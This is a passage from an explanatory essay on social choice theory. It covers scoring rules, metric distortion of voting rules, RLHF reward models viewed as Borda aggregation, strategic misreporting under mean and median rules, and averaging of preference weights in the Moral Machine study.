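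The theory accommodates both patterns but does not determine which one a group should follow. In the examples, a ventilator may do little for a very weak patient, while money reliably helps a poor family. This difference is a reason to look at the effects of each option before concluding that a crisis calls for a different objective.

### Choosing the parameter

Every compromise between the average and the minimum has a parameter that somebody must choose. The table shows how large or small that parameter must be for the group to stop choosing A.

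| Rule | A loses to C when | A loses to D when |
|---|---|---|
| Power mean | p is below −0.9 | p is below 0.86 |
| Mean and minimum mixed | λ is above 0.69 | λ is above 0.06 |
| Hooker and Williams | Δ is above 5.5 | Δ is above 0.5 |
| Mean minus deviation | k is above 0.56 | k is above 0.05 |
| Average with a floor | The floor is above 2 | The floor is above 2 |

Calculating these switching points can make it unnecessary to choose an exact value of λ. If D is available, people who disagree widely about λ can still agree on D, as long as everyone wants at least 6% of the weight on the minimum. If D is unavailable, the choice between A and C depends on a real disagreement about how much to give up for the worst-off.

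Chen and Hooker complain that most parameters have no meaning outside their formula, which is a problem when the exact value matters. Nobody has an intuition about whether α should be 1 or 1.9. Floors and gaps are easier to discuss because they are measured in units of satisfaction, which in practice may be years of life or minutes of delay. But a familiar unit does not justify a particular value, and a rule with an understandable parameter can still have odd effects, as the Hooker–Williams rule does.

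A group can make the parameter α less abstract by agreeing on a sample trade. If it thinks a small gain for someone whose satisfaction is 2 is worth five times the same gain for someone at 10, the power mean must have α = 1. The group can then check this value against a second trade. With α = 1, a small gain at 4 is worth twice the same gain at 8. If the group thinks the gain at 4 is worth three times as much, that implies α = 1.58, and the group must either revise one of its judgements or use a different family of rules.

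Some economists have tried to derive the value of α from general principles. John Nash's bargaining axioms lead to Nash welfare, which corresponds to α = 1. Chen and Hooker object that one of these axioms rules out comparing people's scores, which is necessary to judge whether a result is fair. The axioms are a good reason to use Nash welfare when scores can't be compared, but a group that can compare them has no reason to ignore those comparisons.

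Bertsimas and colleagues suggest looking at the worst-case losses for each value of α. For a group of n people, ignoring constant factors, the guaranteed share of the highest possible total satisfaction shrinks like n^(−α/(1 + α)). The guaranteed lowest score, as a share of the highest attainable minimum, shrinks like n^(−1/α). For 10,000 people, raising α from 1 to 3 reduces the first figure from 1/100 to 1/1,000 and raises the second from 1/10,000 to about 1/22. A manager can use these two curves to decide how much total satisfaction to risk for a higher guaranteed minimum.

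Worst cases may be far from typical, and a manager with good records could instead calculate the same curves from past decisions. But Bertsimas and colleagues prefer a general analysis when the people affected have strongly competing interests. In their example of air traffic control, each airline would lobby for whichever value of α helped it that day, so they recommend fixing α in advance and using it for every decision.

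## What rankings and pairwise choices reveal

All these objectives require satisfaction scores, but most groups never collect any. Committee members rank the candidates or vote for one of them, and people who help train a language model usually pick the better of two answers. These choices show which options a person prefers, but not by how much.

In the ten-person example, the four people in the minority rank the options A, C, B and the six in the majority rank them B, C, A. If the minority gave A a score of 4 instead of 10, nobody's ranking would change, but A's mean would fall from 5.2 to 2.8, below both B's and C's. The same ten rankings can therefore occur whether A has the highest average satisfaction or the lowest. They also do not determine which option has the highest minimum. If the minority scored C at 6 and B at 5, the rankings would stay the same, but B would have the highest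 minimum instead of C.

### Plurality, Borda, veto and Copeland

A positional scoring rule gives an option points for its place on each ballot and adds them up. With three options, suppose first place gets 1 point, last place gets 0 and the middle place gets some number s in between. Plurality, the ordinary method of voting for one option, has s = 0. The Borda count has evenly spaced points, so s = 0.5. Veto, or negative voting, has s = 1, so each person in effect votes against their last choice.

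| Rule | Points for the middle place | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 4 | **6** | 0 |
| Borda | 0.5 | 4 | **6** | 5 |
| Veto | 1 | 4 | 6 | **10** |

Nobody ranks A or B in the middle, so A always has 4 points and B always has 6. C has 10s points and wins when s is above 0.6. No positional scoring rule can select A, the option with the highest average satisfaction.

The Copeland rule uses two-way majority votes instead of points and selects the option that wins the most of them. It selects B again because B is the Condorcet winner.

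### Which rule serves which objective on average

It is understandable that these rules miss A, since an option that six people out of ten rank last is usually a poor one. In *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011) make this idea precise by treating every score as an independent random draw from one distribution and asking which rule does best on average, given the rankings.

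Suppose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. With three options, a person's favourite then has an expected score of 7.5, the middle option 5 and the last 2.5. Someone who saw only the ten ballots would expect the following results.

| Option | Expected mean | Expected lowest score | Expected highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 0.5 | 9.2 |
| B | **5.5** | 0.8 | **9.5** |
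| C | 5.0 | **1.7** | 8.3 |

For the average objective, the best rule awards each place the expected score of an option in that place, whatever the number of people or the distribution of scores. When scores are spread evenly, the expected scores are evenly spaced and the best rule is Borda. If people like most of the options, their top few scores bunch together near the maximum, so the rule should mainly separate the options near the bottom, as veto does. If they dislike most of the options, it should mainly separate those near the top, as plurality does. For example, suppose there are three options, with one point for first place and zero for last. Under an exponential distribution, in which low scores are common and high ones rare, the middle place is worth a third of a point, compared with half a point under Borda.

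Plurality is the natural rule for making the best-off person as satisfied as possible. The highest score in the profile is somebody's score for their favourite, and with independent draws it is equally likely to be anybody's. B therefore has a 60% chance of having received it, A has 40% and C has none. In an earlier draft, Apesteguia and colleagues proved that plurality always selects the option most likely to have the highest score. The same reasoning links veto to the worst-off person. The lowest score in the profile is somebody's score for their last choice, so A has a 60% chance of having received it, B has 40% and C has none.

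The published paper has a more cautious result about expected values. The exact best rule for the minimum objective is usually not a scoring rule. Apesteguia and colleagues approximate it by replacing the distribution of scores at each place with an exponential distribution that has the same mean. Each place then gets its points under the average objective, multiplied by the expected score of a favourite and divided by the expected score at that place. For three evenly spread scores, the middle place is worth 0.5 × 7.5/5 = 0.75 points, so C beats B by 7.5 to 6. The matching calculation for the best-off person gives the middle place 0.25 points.

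### The best points for each power mean

Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, extend the analysis to all the power means, the family that runs from the average through Nash welfare to the minimum. Let Uₖ be the score that a person gives to the option they rank in place k. The best number of points for that place is

sₖ = expected value of (Uₖᵖ − 1)/p

or the expected value of log Uₖ when p = 0. The formula works because ranking options by a power mean is the same as ranking them by a sum of transformed scores. A ballot shows only the place of each option, so the best estimate of a person's contribution to that sum is the expected transformed score for the place.

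With three options and scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, the middle place gets 2/(p + 3) points on a scale from 0 for last place to 1 for first. This is 0.5 for the average and 0.67 for Nash welfare, and C overtakes B when p falls below 1/3. A group that wants to maximise Nash welfare and has only the ballots should therefore choose C, although A has the highest Nash welfare under the actual scores. For this distribution, the theorem stops applying at p = −0.5 because scores near zero dominate the calculation.

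The results assume that scores are independent between people and come from the same distribution for everyone, and that no option is more popular than another in advance. For the average, the rule is best for a group of any size. For other finite values of p, it is best in the limit of a large group, although Armstrong and Mattei also give an exact version for Nash welfare. If each person's scores for different options are also independent, then in a large group plain veto is best for the minimum and plain plurality for the maximum. The 0.75 points that Apesteguia and colleagues give the middle place therefore rise to a full point as the group grows, because the lowest score then almost certainly comes from somebody who ranks the option last.

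Independence also makes the choice of rule less important. If a million people's scores are independent draws from the same distribution, every option has almost the same mean score, and a random winner does nearly as well as the best one. Armstrong and Mattei therefore compare rules by how much of the gap between a random winner and the best winner each rule closes.

The simulations used 100 voters and 20 options. The best points followed a similar curve across all six distributions with independent scores. When p was low, the points stayed high until the last few places and then dropped steeply. When p was above 1, they dropped steeply at the top. Each familiar rule, including plurality, veto and Borda, did significantly worse than the best points for some values of p.

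They then dropped the assumptions. When some options were more popular than others, the curve kept roughly the same shape but drifted away from the formula as the differences in popularity grew. They also placed voters and options at random in a space and let satisfaction fall with distance. No formula is known for this case, so they searched for good points by computer, using 20,000 simulated elections to choose them and another 20,000 to test them. The best points took shapes unlike those of any familiar rule. When the space was a cube, though, Borda did about as well as the points they found, whatever the value of p. This is encouraging for Borda, since a model in which people can have similar tastes is more realistic than one in which tastes are independent.

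A scoring rule can also use chance, giving each option a probability of winning in proportion to its points. When scores are independent, the best such rule for every power mean is to draw one ballot and choose its favourite. Because one person's ranking contains no information about anyone else's satisfaction, replacing their first choice with their second only makes them worse off. But these lotteries closed much less of the gap than the rules without chance.

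### Distances and the worst case

A rule that does well on average can still do badly for a particular group. Distortion measures the worst case: the most times better the best option could be than the one the rule selects, across all the scores consistent with a given set of ballots. If scores can be any size, distortion has no limit, because a minority's score for a losing option could be a million. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) note in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* that even if everybody's scores share a fixed scale, the worst case grows with the number of options.

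Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl (2015), in *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*, showed that a mild assumption keeps the ratio small. People and options are points in a space, and a person's dissatisfaction with an option, which the paper calls its cost, is the distance between the two. Everybody ranks the options from nearest to furthest, and the rule is given these rankings but not the distances. The space can be any that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

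The ten people fit this model if an option's cost is 10 minus its score, and choosing B then costs about 1.2 times as much in total as choosing A. To find the worst case that the rankings allow, let d be the distance between A and B. Each of the six people who prefer B must be at least d/2 from A, since otherwise they would be closer to A than to B. A's total cost is therefore at least 3d. B costs those six no more than A does, and it costs each of the other four at most d more than A does. It follows that

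B's total cost / A's total cost ≤ 1 + 4d/3d ≈ 2.33

The same limit applies when comparing B with C, but A and C could each cost four times as much as B. If a group has only these rankings, B is the safest choice for keeping the total cost low, even though A happens to be better.

The worst case is higher when a group splits evenly between two options, X and Y. A deterministic rule, meaning one that doesn't use chance, has to pick one, say Y. Suppose the options are 2 units apart, X's supporters are exactly at X, and Y's supporters are almost halfway between the two but slightly closer to Y. For each pair of people with opposite preferences, Y costs about 2 + 1 = 3 and X costs about 0 + 1 = 1. No deterministic rule can therefore guarantee a distortion below 3. Tossing a coin gives an expected cost of about 2, so the distortion in this example falls to about 2.

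Anshelevich and colleagues proved that Copeland's distortion is at most 5 and that many scoring rules do far worse. They conjectured that some rule could reach 3, and Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found one in 2020. A simpler rule with the same guarantee, Plurality Veto, first gives each option one point for every first-place vote. Voters then take turns removing a point from their least favourite option among those that still have points, and the last option left wins. In the example, C starts with no points, the minority removes points from B and the majority removes them from A, so B wins.

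These guarantees also give some protection to the people furthest from the chosen option. Cai and colleagues cite a result that a rule with distortion D for the average distance has distortion at most D + 2 for a wide class of other objectives, including the largest distance for any one person. So if a rule guarantees a distortion of at most 3 for the average, the largest distance is at most 5 times the smallest that any option could achieve.

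### Lotteries and how much they need to know

Randomization can lower the distortion for total cost, but how far depends on the information the voting rule can use. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) collects the best possible guarantees.

| Information available to the rule | Lowest distortion of any lottery |
|---|---|
| Which option wins each two-way vote | 4 |
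| The share of votes in each two-way vote | 3 |
| How many people rank each set of three options in each order | 2.33 |
| Everybody's full ranking | Between 2.113 and 2.125 |

Drawing one ballot at random already guarantees a bound slightly below 3. Researchers first beat 3 by a fixed amount in 2024, with a bound of 2.753. In 2026, several groups lowered it to 2.5, then 2.144 and finally 2.1248. Cai and colleagues proved the 2.1248 bound, and the main ideas for their analysis came from two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

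Their lottery comes from a game. One player draws several options at random from a lottery, the opponent names a single challenger, and a randomly chosen voter picks their favourite among all of them. The group uses the lottery that gives the opponent the smallest chance of winning. When the first player draws two options, the distortion is at most 7/3, or about 2.33, and the rule uses only which option people like best in each set of three. Cai and colleagues lower this bound to 2.1248 by changing how the game scores a challenger that beats part of the lottery.

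A lottery over many options may include some that most people find unacceptable, and it is hard to explain and check. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, proved that a lottery over just two options can always beat 3. The improvement they can prove for every election is extremely small, and no such lottery can guarantee less than 7/3. The result is much better when one option has many supporters. If a share r of the group ranks the same option first, a lottery over two options has a distortion of at most

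3 − 2r²/(1 − r + r²)

In the ten-person example, r is 0.6. The group would choose B with 79% probability and A with 21%, and its worst case would fall from 2.33 to 2.05.

### Guarantees for the median

Copeland guarantees a median cost of at most 5 times the optimum, the best any deterministic rule can do from rankings alone. *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* shows that lotteries can lower this guarantee to 4, but that no lottery can guarantee less than 3.

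An example with eleven people shows why 3 is the limit. Ten of them prefer W to X and one prefers X. If the ten are all at W, the median cost of W is 0 and that of X is positive, so a rule that gives X any chance at all has infinite distortion. The rule must therefore choose W for certain. But the same ballots could come from a different arrangement, with the options 2 units apart:

| People | Distance to W | Distance to X |
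|---|---|---|
| 5, almost halfway between | Just under 1 | Just over 1 |
| 1, beyond X | 3 | 1 |
| 5, far away from both | Very large | Very large |

The median cost, which is the sixth-lowest, is 3 for W and about 1 for X, so W's is about three times as high. The example also rules out drawing one ballot at random. That method does well for the total cost, but it gives X a one in eleven chance of winning, so its distortion for the median is infinite.

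The guarantee of 4 relies on two bounds on median cost. If an option beats another in a two-way vote, its median cost is at most three times as high. The second bound applies to the uncovered set, which includes the Copeland winners and consists of the options that beat every other option either directly or through a third one. Any option in this set has a median cost at most five times the lowest possible. Whichever option is best, a suitable lottery over the set has at most a one-half chance of picking an option that the best one beats. The ratio of the picked option's median cost to the lowest possible is at most 5 in that case and at most 3 otherwise, so it averages at most 4.

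### Averages and maximums across groups

Members of a university department may care about their own research group more than about the whole department. In *Metric distortion under group-fair objectives*, Amanatidis, Anshelevich and colleagues (2026) study two objectives for such cases. Max-of-Avg takes the average cost within each group and minimises the largest of these averages. Avg-of-Max takes the largest individual cost within each group and minimises the average of these.

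Max-of-Avg and Avg-of-Max can select different options. Suppose the options are at 0 and 1 on a line, two groups of two people are at 0, and a third group of two is at 2. The groups' average distances are 0, 0 and 2 from the option at 0, and 1, 1 and 1 from the option at 1, so Max-of-Avg selects the option at 1. Everyone in a group is at the same point, so each group's largest distance equals its average. These largest distances average 2/3 for the option at 0 and 1 for the option at 1, so Avg-of-Max selects the option at 0.

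Amanatidis and colleagues found the best guarantees for rules that use neither chance nor information about who belongs to which group. In the table, k is the number of groups.

| Objective | Rule knows all distances | Rule knows only rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Max-of-Avg | 3 | 5 |
| Avg-of-Max, groups of equal size | 3 | 5 |
| Avg-of-Max, groups of any size | k | 2k + 1 |

The middle column shows that perfect information about satisfaction is not enough for these objectives. Suppose the options are at 1 and 3, with ten people at 0, ninety at 2 and ten at 4. The arrangement is symmetrical, so neither option looks better. If the rule selects the option at 1, the ten people at 4 may form one group, with an average distance of 3 from that option. Each of the other ten groups may have one person at 0 and nine at 2. Choosing the option at 3 would then have given a largest group average of 1.2,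 so the largest average under the chosen option is 2.5 times as high. With larger groups of the same kind, the ratio approaches 3.

With two options, a rule that knows the groups can guarantee 3 from rankings alone. With more than two, Amanatidis and colleagues reach 3 only by also using the distances between the options, and it is not known whether rankings alone are enough.

### Training language models on pairwise choices

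Developers of language models have the same problem of limited information. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores each answer with a single number, then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when people disagree, fitting one reward model to all their choices amounts to applying a voting rule.

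The usual reward model predicts that the share of people who prefer answer x to answer y is σ(r(x) − r(y)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Halpern and colleagues show that the rewards rank the answers by their Borda scores in an idealised setting, where the developers know the true share for every pair and each answer can have any reward.

At the best fit, an answer's predicted share of votes, averaged over its comparisons with other answers, equals its actual average share, which is its Borda score. Otherwise, a small change to the answer's reward would improve the predictions. Since the predicted share rises with the reward, an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

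Suppose answers A, B and C win an average of 40%, 60% and 50% of the votes in their comparisons. The best-fitting rewards are about −0.27, 0.27 and 0. With these rewards, the model matches each answer's average but not the individual comparisons. It predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A and 57% prefer B to C, whereas the true share is 60% in both cases.

Borda tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. Critics say this rewards blandness. Before fitting the model, many developers replace the share of people who prefer each answer in a pair with the majority's choice, which turns the rule into Copeland.

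Near-copies are a bigger problem for language models than for elections, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Suppose the ten people also see two slightly worse versions of A, which everybody ranks just below the original. With 4 points for first place and 0 for last, A now has 28 points and B has 24, so A wins even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, but this requires defining how close two answers must be to count as neighbours.

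Real reward models also cannot set each answer's reward independently, because the same parameters determine the rewards of all answers. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can score one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first. The Borda result therefore describes what the method aims to do better than what it does in practice.

### How far average satisfaction can fall short

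Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), whose work Halpern and colleagues summarise, calculated how much average satisfaction can fall. They put everyone's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumed that a person prefers x to y with probability σ(η × the difference in score), where η measures how reliably people choose the answer they like more.

Suppose η is 10. Option A gives 30% of people a score of 1 and the rest 0, while option B gives that same 30% a score of 0 and the rest 0.1. The first group nearly always chooses A. The others score only 0.1 higher under B, so they choose it about 73% of the time. B therefore gets 51% of the votes and the higher reward, although its average satisfaction is 0.07 and A's is 0.3.

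The curve σ causes this result because it flattens at both ends, so someone with ten times as much at stake is only slightly more likely to choose their preferred option. If the probability rose linearly with the difference in scores, we could calculate the exact difference in average satisfaction from the vote shares.

If developers train the language model purely to maximise the learned reward, the distortion of reward learning for large η is at least about η and at most some multiple of η². More reliable choices therefore make the worst case worse, because they contain less information about how strongly people feel. With a single comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It trains the model towards a lottery over answers that no other answer beats on average, without fitting a reward.

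### What richer questions would recover

Egalitarian objectives are harder to optimise using pairwise choices. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both have a mean of 2, but Nash welfare favours the first. A single comparison per person cannot show whether an answer is worth the same to everybody or divides the group. Two answers would each get half the votes if everybody were indifferent and picked at random, but also if half the people strongly preferred one and half strongly preferred the other.

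A second question can separate these groups. If we put the same choice to each person twice, indifferent people will contradict themselves half the time, while people with strong preferences will almost always repeat their answer. Chidambaram and colleagues and Ge and colleagues proved more generally that, in their models, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people have each type of preference, provided the answers and preferences meet some fairly mild conditions. Developers could then optimise any of the objectives. Asking people for the best of three answers can reveal this too under suitable conditions, and the time people take to decide may also show how strongly they feel.

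Even with richer questions, the group still has to compare satisfaction between people. Asking the ten people about gambles, for example, would show the group where C lies between each person's best and worst options, but not that the minority has twice as much at stake as the majority. The group still could not tell that A has the highest average.

Models based on σ fill this gap by assuming that η is the same for everybody, so they treat everyone who chooses B over A 73% of the time as having the same amount at stake. If some people answer more carelessly than others, the models will underestimate how much those people have at stake.

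## How people can gain by misreporting

People can get a result they prefer by reporting false scores. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain this way, whatever the others report. None of the three objectives is strategyproof when people score a list of options, but they differ in how many people have to lie and what they can achieve by lying.

### False scores in the ten-person example

With honest scores, the average objective selects A, which has a mean of 5.2 against 4.2 for B. If all six majority members instead report 0 for A and 10 for B, the means become 4 and 6, and B wins. The minority cannot respond by exaggerating too, because its members already score A at 10 and B at 0. When everybody uses the whole scale, the larger bloc wins, as it did under range normalisation.

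One person cannot bring this about alone. Each majority member who exaggerates cuts A's 10-point lead by 5, so two of them produce a tie and three put B ahead. The four minority members can fall back on C by each reporting 10 for it, which raises C's total from 30 to 58. That beats B's 57 if five majority members exaggerate, but not B's 60 if all six do.

Under the minimum objective, one member can change the group's choice by lying. If a minority member reports 0 for C, the lowest scores are 2 for A and 0 for the other two options, so the group switches from C to A and the liar gets 10 points instead of 3. A majority member can respond by reporting 0 for A, which gives every option a minimum of 0. If the group then picked one of the three at random, minority members would expect 4.3 points and majority members 4, more than the 3 that everyone gets when everyone is honest.

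Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest scores, so C wins again. A second minority member can then report 0 for C, a second majority member can report 0 for A, and so on. The choice flips between A and C until four people on each side have lied, and then B wins.

| Objective | Honest choice | Fewest people who can gain, and how | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A | Three majority members: 0 for A, 10 for B | B |
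| Median | B | Nobody | – |
| Minimum | C | One minority member: 0 for C | A |
| Nash welfare | A | One majority member: 0 for A | C |
| Largest regret | A | One majority member: 10 for B | C |

In the last row, a majority member who exaggerates their liking for B appears to lose 8 points under A and only 7 under C. No one can gain by misreporting under the median objective in this example, because the majority already has its favourite, and the minority can neither lower its scores for B below 0 nor raise the fifth-lowest score of A or C. This is not true of the median objective in general.

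### Choosing an amount

The median's reputation for discouraging lies comes from a different kind of decision, in which the group has to agree on a number. Suppose three flatmates want the heating set to 18, 20 and 25 degrees. The mean of their proposals is 21. The first flatmate can lower the mean to 18 by proposing 9, and the third can then raise it to 25 by proposing 46. Anyone whose ideal differs from the mean has a reason to exaggerate the difference.

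The median of the honest proposals is 20. If the first flatmate proposes 9, the median stays at 20, because their honest proposal was already below it. They can move the median only by proposing more than 20, which would make the room even warmer. Likewise, the third flatmate can only move it by making the room even colder, and the second already has their ideal temperature.

Maximising the lowest satisfaction does not protect against misreporting. If satisfaction falls equally fast in both directions, this objective sets the heating halfway between the two extreme proposals, at 21.5. The first flatmate can lower it to 18 by proposing 11.

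The argument for the median requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it on either side. People whose preferences don't have this shape can sometimes gain by misreporting. Suppose three people propose spending 0, 50 and 100 on a party, and the third would rather have no party than a half-funded one. The median is 50, the third person's worst result. If that person proposes 0 instead, the median falls to 0, which they prefer.

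Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out which other rules prevent people from gaining by misreporting, as the median does. The theorem covers rules under which people with single-peaked preferences report only their favourite amount. Any such rule that is strategyproof, treats everyone alike and satisfies the Pareto condition must take the median of people's proposals together with some fixed ballots, which are numbers set in advance. There must be fewer fixed ballots than people.

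With three flatmates, there can be two fixed ballots. Setting them at 22 and 24 gives a median of 22. Setting both very low selects the lowest proposal, and setting both very high selects the highest. Flatmates still can't gain by lying, because each fixed ballot has the same effect as an extra flatmate whose vote never changes.

Single-peakedness matters because of an impossibility theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. When there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, a strategyproof voting rule that doesn't use chance and allows every option to win must always choose the same person's favorite. The theorem doesn't apply to Moulin's rules because single-peakedness excludes some of those rankings.

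### Why the best median grade is different

Supporters of majority judgment have used the same argument. Laslier accepts it for a group grading a single candidate, if each voter wants the group's grade to be as close as possible to their own. When the group chooses between several candidates, voters care about who wins, so the argument no longer applies.

Here is an example with three people and two options:

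| | Ann | Bob | Cat | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Y | 7 | 8 | 3 | **7** |

Y wins, although Ann prefers X. If Ann reports 0 for Y instead of her honest score of 7, Y's median falls to 3 and X wins. The new median is further from Ann's honest opinion of Y, but the lie gets her the outcome she wanted.

Laslier makes a similar point about a stylised version of the 2000 American election, in which Ralph Nader wins with a median mark of 6 out of 20. Al Gore's supporters are unwise to give Nader a 6. If some of them, just over 2% of the electorate, lowered that mark to 0, Nader's median would fall to 0 and Gore would win.

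The median removes some reasons to exaggerate. A voter who already scores X above the relevant grade and Y below it gains nothing by moving the scores further apart, whereas under the average objective every extra point helps. Ann could gain because neither of her scores was below the median. Laslier concludes that the best tactic is still to raise the candidate you want and lower the main rival, as it is under the Borda count or an average of scores.

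Whether the median is much harder to manipulate in practice therefore depends on how often people can gain by misreporting. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2003) studied this in *On Some Limitations of the Median Voting Rule*, for the version of the rule that uses ranks instead of grades. Supporters of that version had argued that it would be less open to manipulation than Borda. Gehrlein and Lepelley found that plurality is only slightly more likely to be manipulable than the median rule, and that Copeland is less likely to be. Borda, plurality and Copeland were all more likely than the median rule to produce a clear winner and to elect the Condorcet winner. They conclude that the median rule is not a viable replacement for plurality or Copeland.

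### What happens when everybody exaggerates

A rule that rewards exaggeration may still give reasonable results once everybody exaggerates. Renault and Trannoy (2003) analysed this in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* for groups that average people's proposals. In their model, everybody proposes a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a budget to spend on one of two services. Preferences are single-peaked, and everybody knows what the others want.

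In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own proposal. If the average proposal is below your ideal, you gain by raising yours until the average reaches your ideal or your proposal reaches 1. If the average is above your ideal, you gain by lowering your proposal until the average reaches your ideal or your proposal reaches 0. In equilibrium, therefore, everybody who wants more than the average proposes 1, and everybody who wants less proposes 0. Only people whose ideal is exactly the average may propose something in between.

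With four people whose ideals are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the first two propose 1, the others propose 0, and the result is 0.5. Renault and Trannoy proved that the equilibrium result is always unique. For n people with equal influence, it is

result = median of the n ideals and the numbers 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n

This is one of Moulin's rules, with the fixed ballots spread evenly over the range. In the example, these ballots are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the median of all seven numbers is 0.5. A group could therefore use this formula directly and get the same result from honest proposals.

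The formula can also be defended as fair. In *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location*, Aziz, Lam and colleagues (2021) measured satisfaction as 1 minus the distance between the result and a person's ideal. They required that whenever a share s of the group has the same ideal, each of those people has a satisfaction of at least s. The median with evenly spaced fixed ballots is the only strategyproof rule that guarantees this.

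Suppose 60 people want to spend 10% of a budget on Arabic-language schools and 40 people want to spend 80%. Majority rule gives 10%, which leaves the minority with a satisfaction of 0.3, below its 0.4 share of the population. Averaging honest proposals would give 38%. But under averaging, people can exaggerate to pull the result toward what they want. In equilibrium, the minority proposes 100%, the majority proposes 0%, and the result is 40%.

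### When averaging helps a minority

The minority does better here because the majority cannot propose less than 0, even though its members would like to lower the result further. If the majority wanted 45% instead of 10%, its members could get exactly that by proposing about 8% each, and the minority would gain nothing from averaging.

Renault and Trannoy's general condition follows the same logic. They call a minority protected if switching from majority rule to averaging moves the result towards the ideal of the minority's median member without overshooting it. This always happens if the minority's share of the votes lies between the result under majority rule and that member's ideal. In the schools example, the minority's 40% share lies between the majority-rule result of 10% and the member's ideal of 80%. Averaging therefore helps a minority of any given size once the majority's choice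 is extreme enough.

Averaging can also hurt a minority. With equal votes and no limits on proposals, the equilibrium under averaging is never further from 50% than the result of majority rule. Suppose 45% of members want to spend 20% of the budget on a service, 35% want to spend 70% and 20% want to spend 90%. Majority rule gives 70%. Under averaging, the first group proposes 0% and the other two propose 100%, so the result is 55%, which is worse for the people who want 90%.

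Several tax systems work like this kind of vote. In Ontario, households could direct their property taxes to either Catholic or public schools. If every household paid the same tax, a Catholic minority would do better than under majority rule. But wealthier households pay more property tax, so they have more influence over the split, and Ontario's Catholics were poorer than average. Renault and Trannoy conclude that the system may have left Catholics worse off than majority rule would have, although this is unlikely if the majority would give Catholic schools almost nothing.

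Their other case is the European Union's 1992 dispute over funds for poorer regions. Five countries wanted more than the eventual compromise of about 0.4% of the Union's GDP, and seven wanted less. The five had 31 of the 76 votes in the Council. If countries could propose anything from 0 to 1% of GDP, averaging would give 0.41%. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Renault and Trannoy had no firm basis for the 1% ceiling. With a 2% ceiling, the same calculation would give 0.82%, if the five countries wanted at least that much.

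### Averaging preference weights

Averaging protects minorities much less when people vote on the weights in a formula instead of on the result. In the Moral Machine, an online study, millions of people said whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed using the answers to estimate how much weight each person gives to features of a crash, such as the victims' ages. The car would then score the possible outcomes using the average of everyone's weights and choose the one with the highest score.

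In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied this method in a simplified population where a minority makes up a share α and everyone within a group has the same weights. We can picture each set of weights as an arrow of length 1. Only the direction of the averaged arrow matters, because changing its length does not change which outcome scores higher.

If pairs of outcomes are equally likely to differ in any direction, two arrows disagree on a share of pairs equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. Two groups at right angles to each other disagree on half of all pairs. When both are honest, the averaged arrow lies between theirs, and the minority wins a share of the disputed pairs equal to

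angle from the majority's arrow to the average / angle between the two groups' arrows

For a minority of 40% at right angles to the majority, the first angle is 33.7°, so the minority wins 33.7/90, or 37%, of the disputes.

| Minority's share of the population | Disputes won, groups 90° apart | Disputes won, groups 150° apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 25% | 20% | 9% |
| 40% | 37% | 26% |

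The minority always gets less than its proportional share, and the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. When the two groups' arrows point in nearly opposite directions, they largely cancel out, leaving mostly the majority's.

Lying makes things worse for the minority. Whatever the minority reports, the majority is large enough to shift its own report the other way so that the average points in exactly the direction the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues therefore find that the majority wins every dispute whenever there is a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which each group settles on a single definite report.

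When the minority makes up 40% of the group, it reports an arrow at right angles to the majority's true one, and the majority tilts its report by 41.8° in the opposite direction, so the two sideways pulls cancel out. In general, the tilt is the angle whose sine is α/(1 − α), where α is the minority's share. An equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups' true arrows is less than 180° minus the tilt, which is 138.2° for a 40% minority. Groups of similar size with nearly opposite views therefore have no stable pair of reports, since one side always has a reason to change its report.

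In the vote on the schools budget, the majority could not cancel out the minority's proposals because it could not propose less than 0. Arrows, however, can point in any direction, so the majority never reaches such a limit.

The finding about honest groups is more relevant to the Moral Machine, because people need to know the relative sizes of the groups and the direction of the average to lie successfully, and respondents to an online survey are unlikely to know these. Feffer and colleagues also let people report their weights directly, whereas the survey asked respondents to choose between two options at a time.

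They consider three other ways of combining the weights:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each weight separately. No individual can gain by lying, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to everybody's arrows. It is not generally strategyproof.
- Random dictatorship works like the random ballot and uses the weights of whoever is drawn. Nobody has a reason to lie.

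Random dictatorship is the only one of these that is both strategyproof and proportional, but a single draw would let one stranger decide how every car behaves. Drawing a new person for each crash would spread the results more evenly but make the cars unpredictable. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula alone can settle such conflicts, and they recommend discussion alongside voting.

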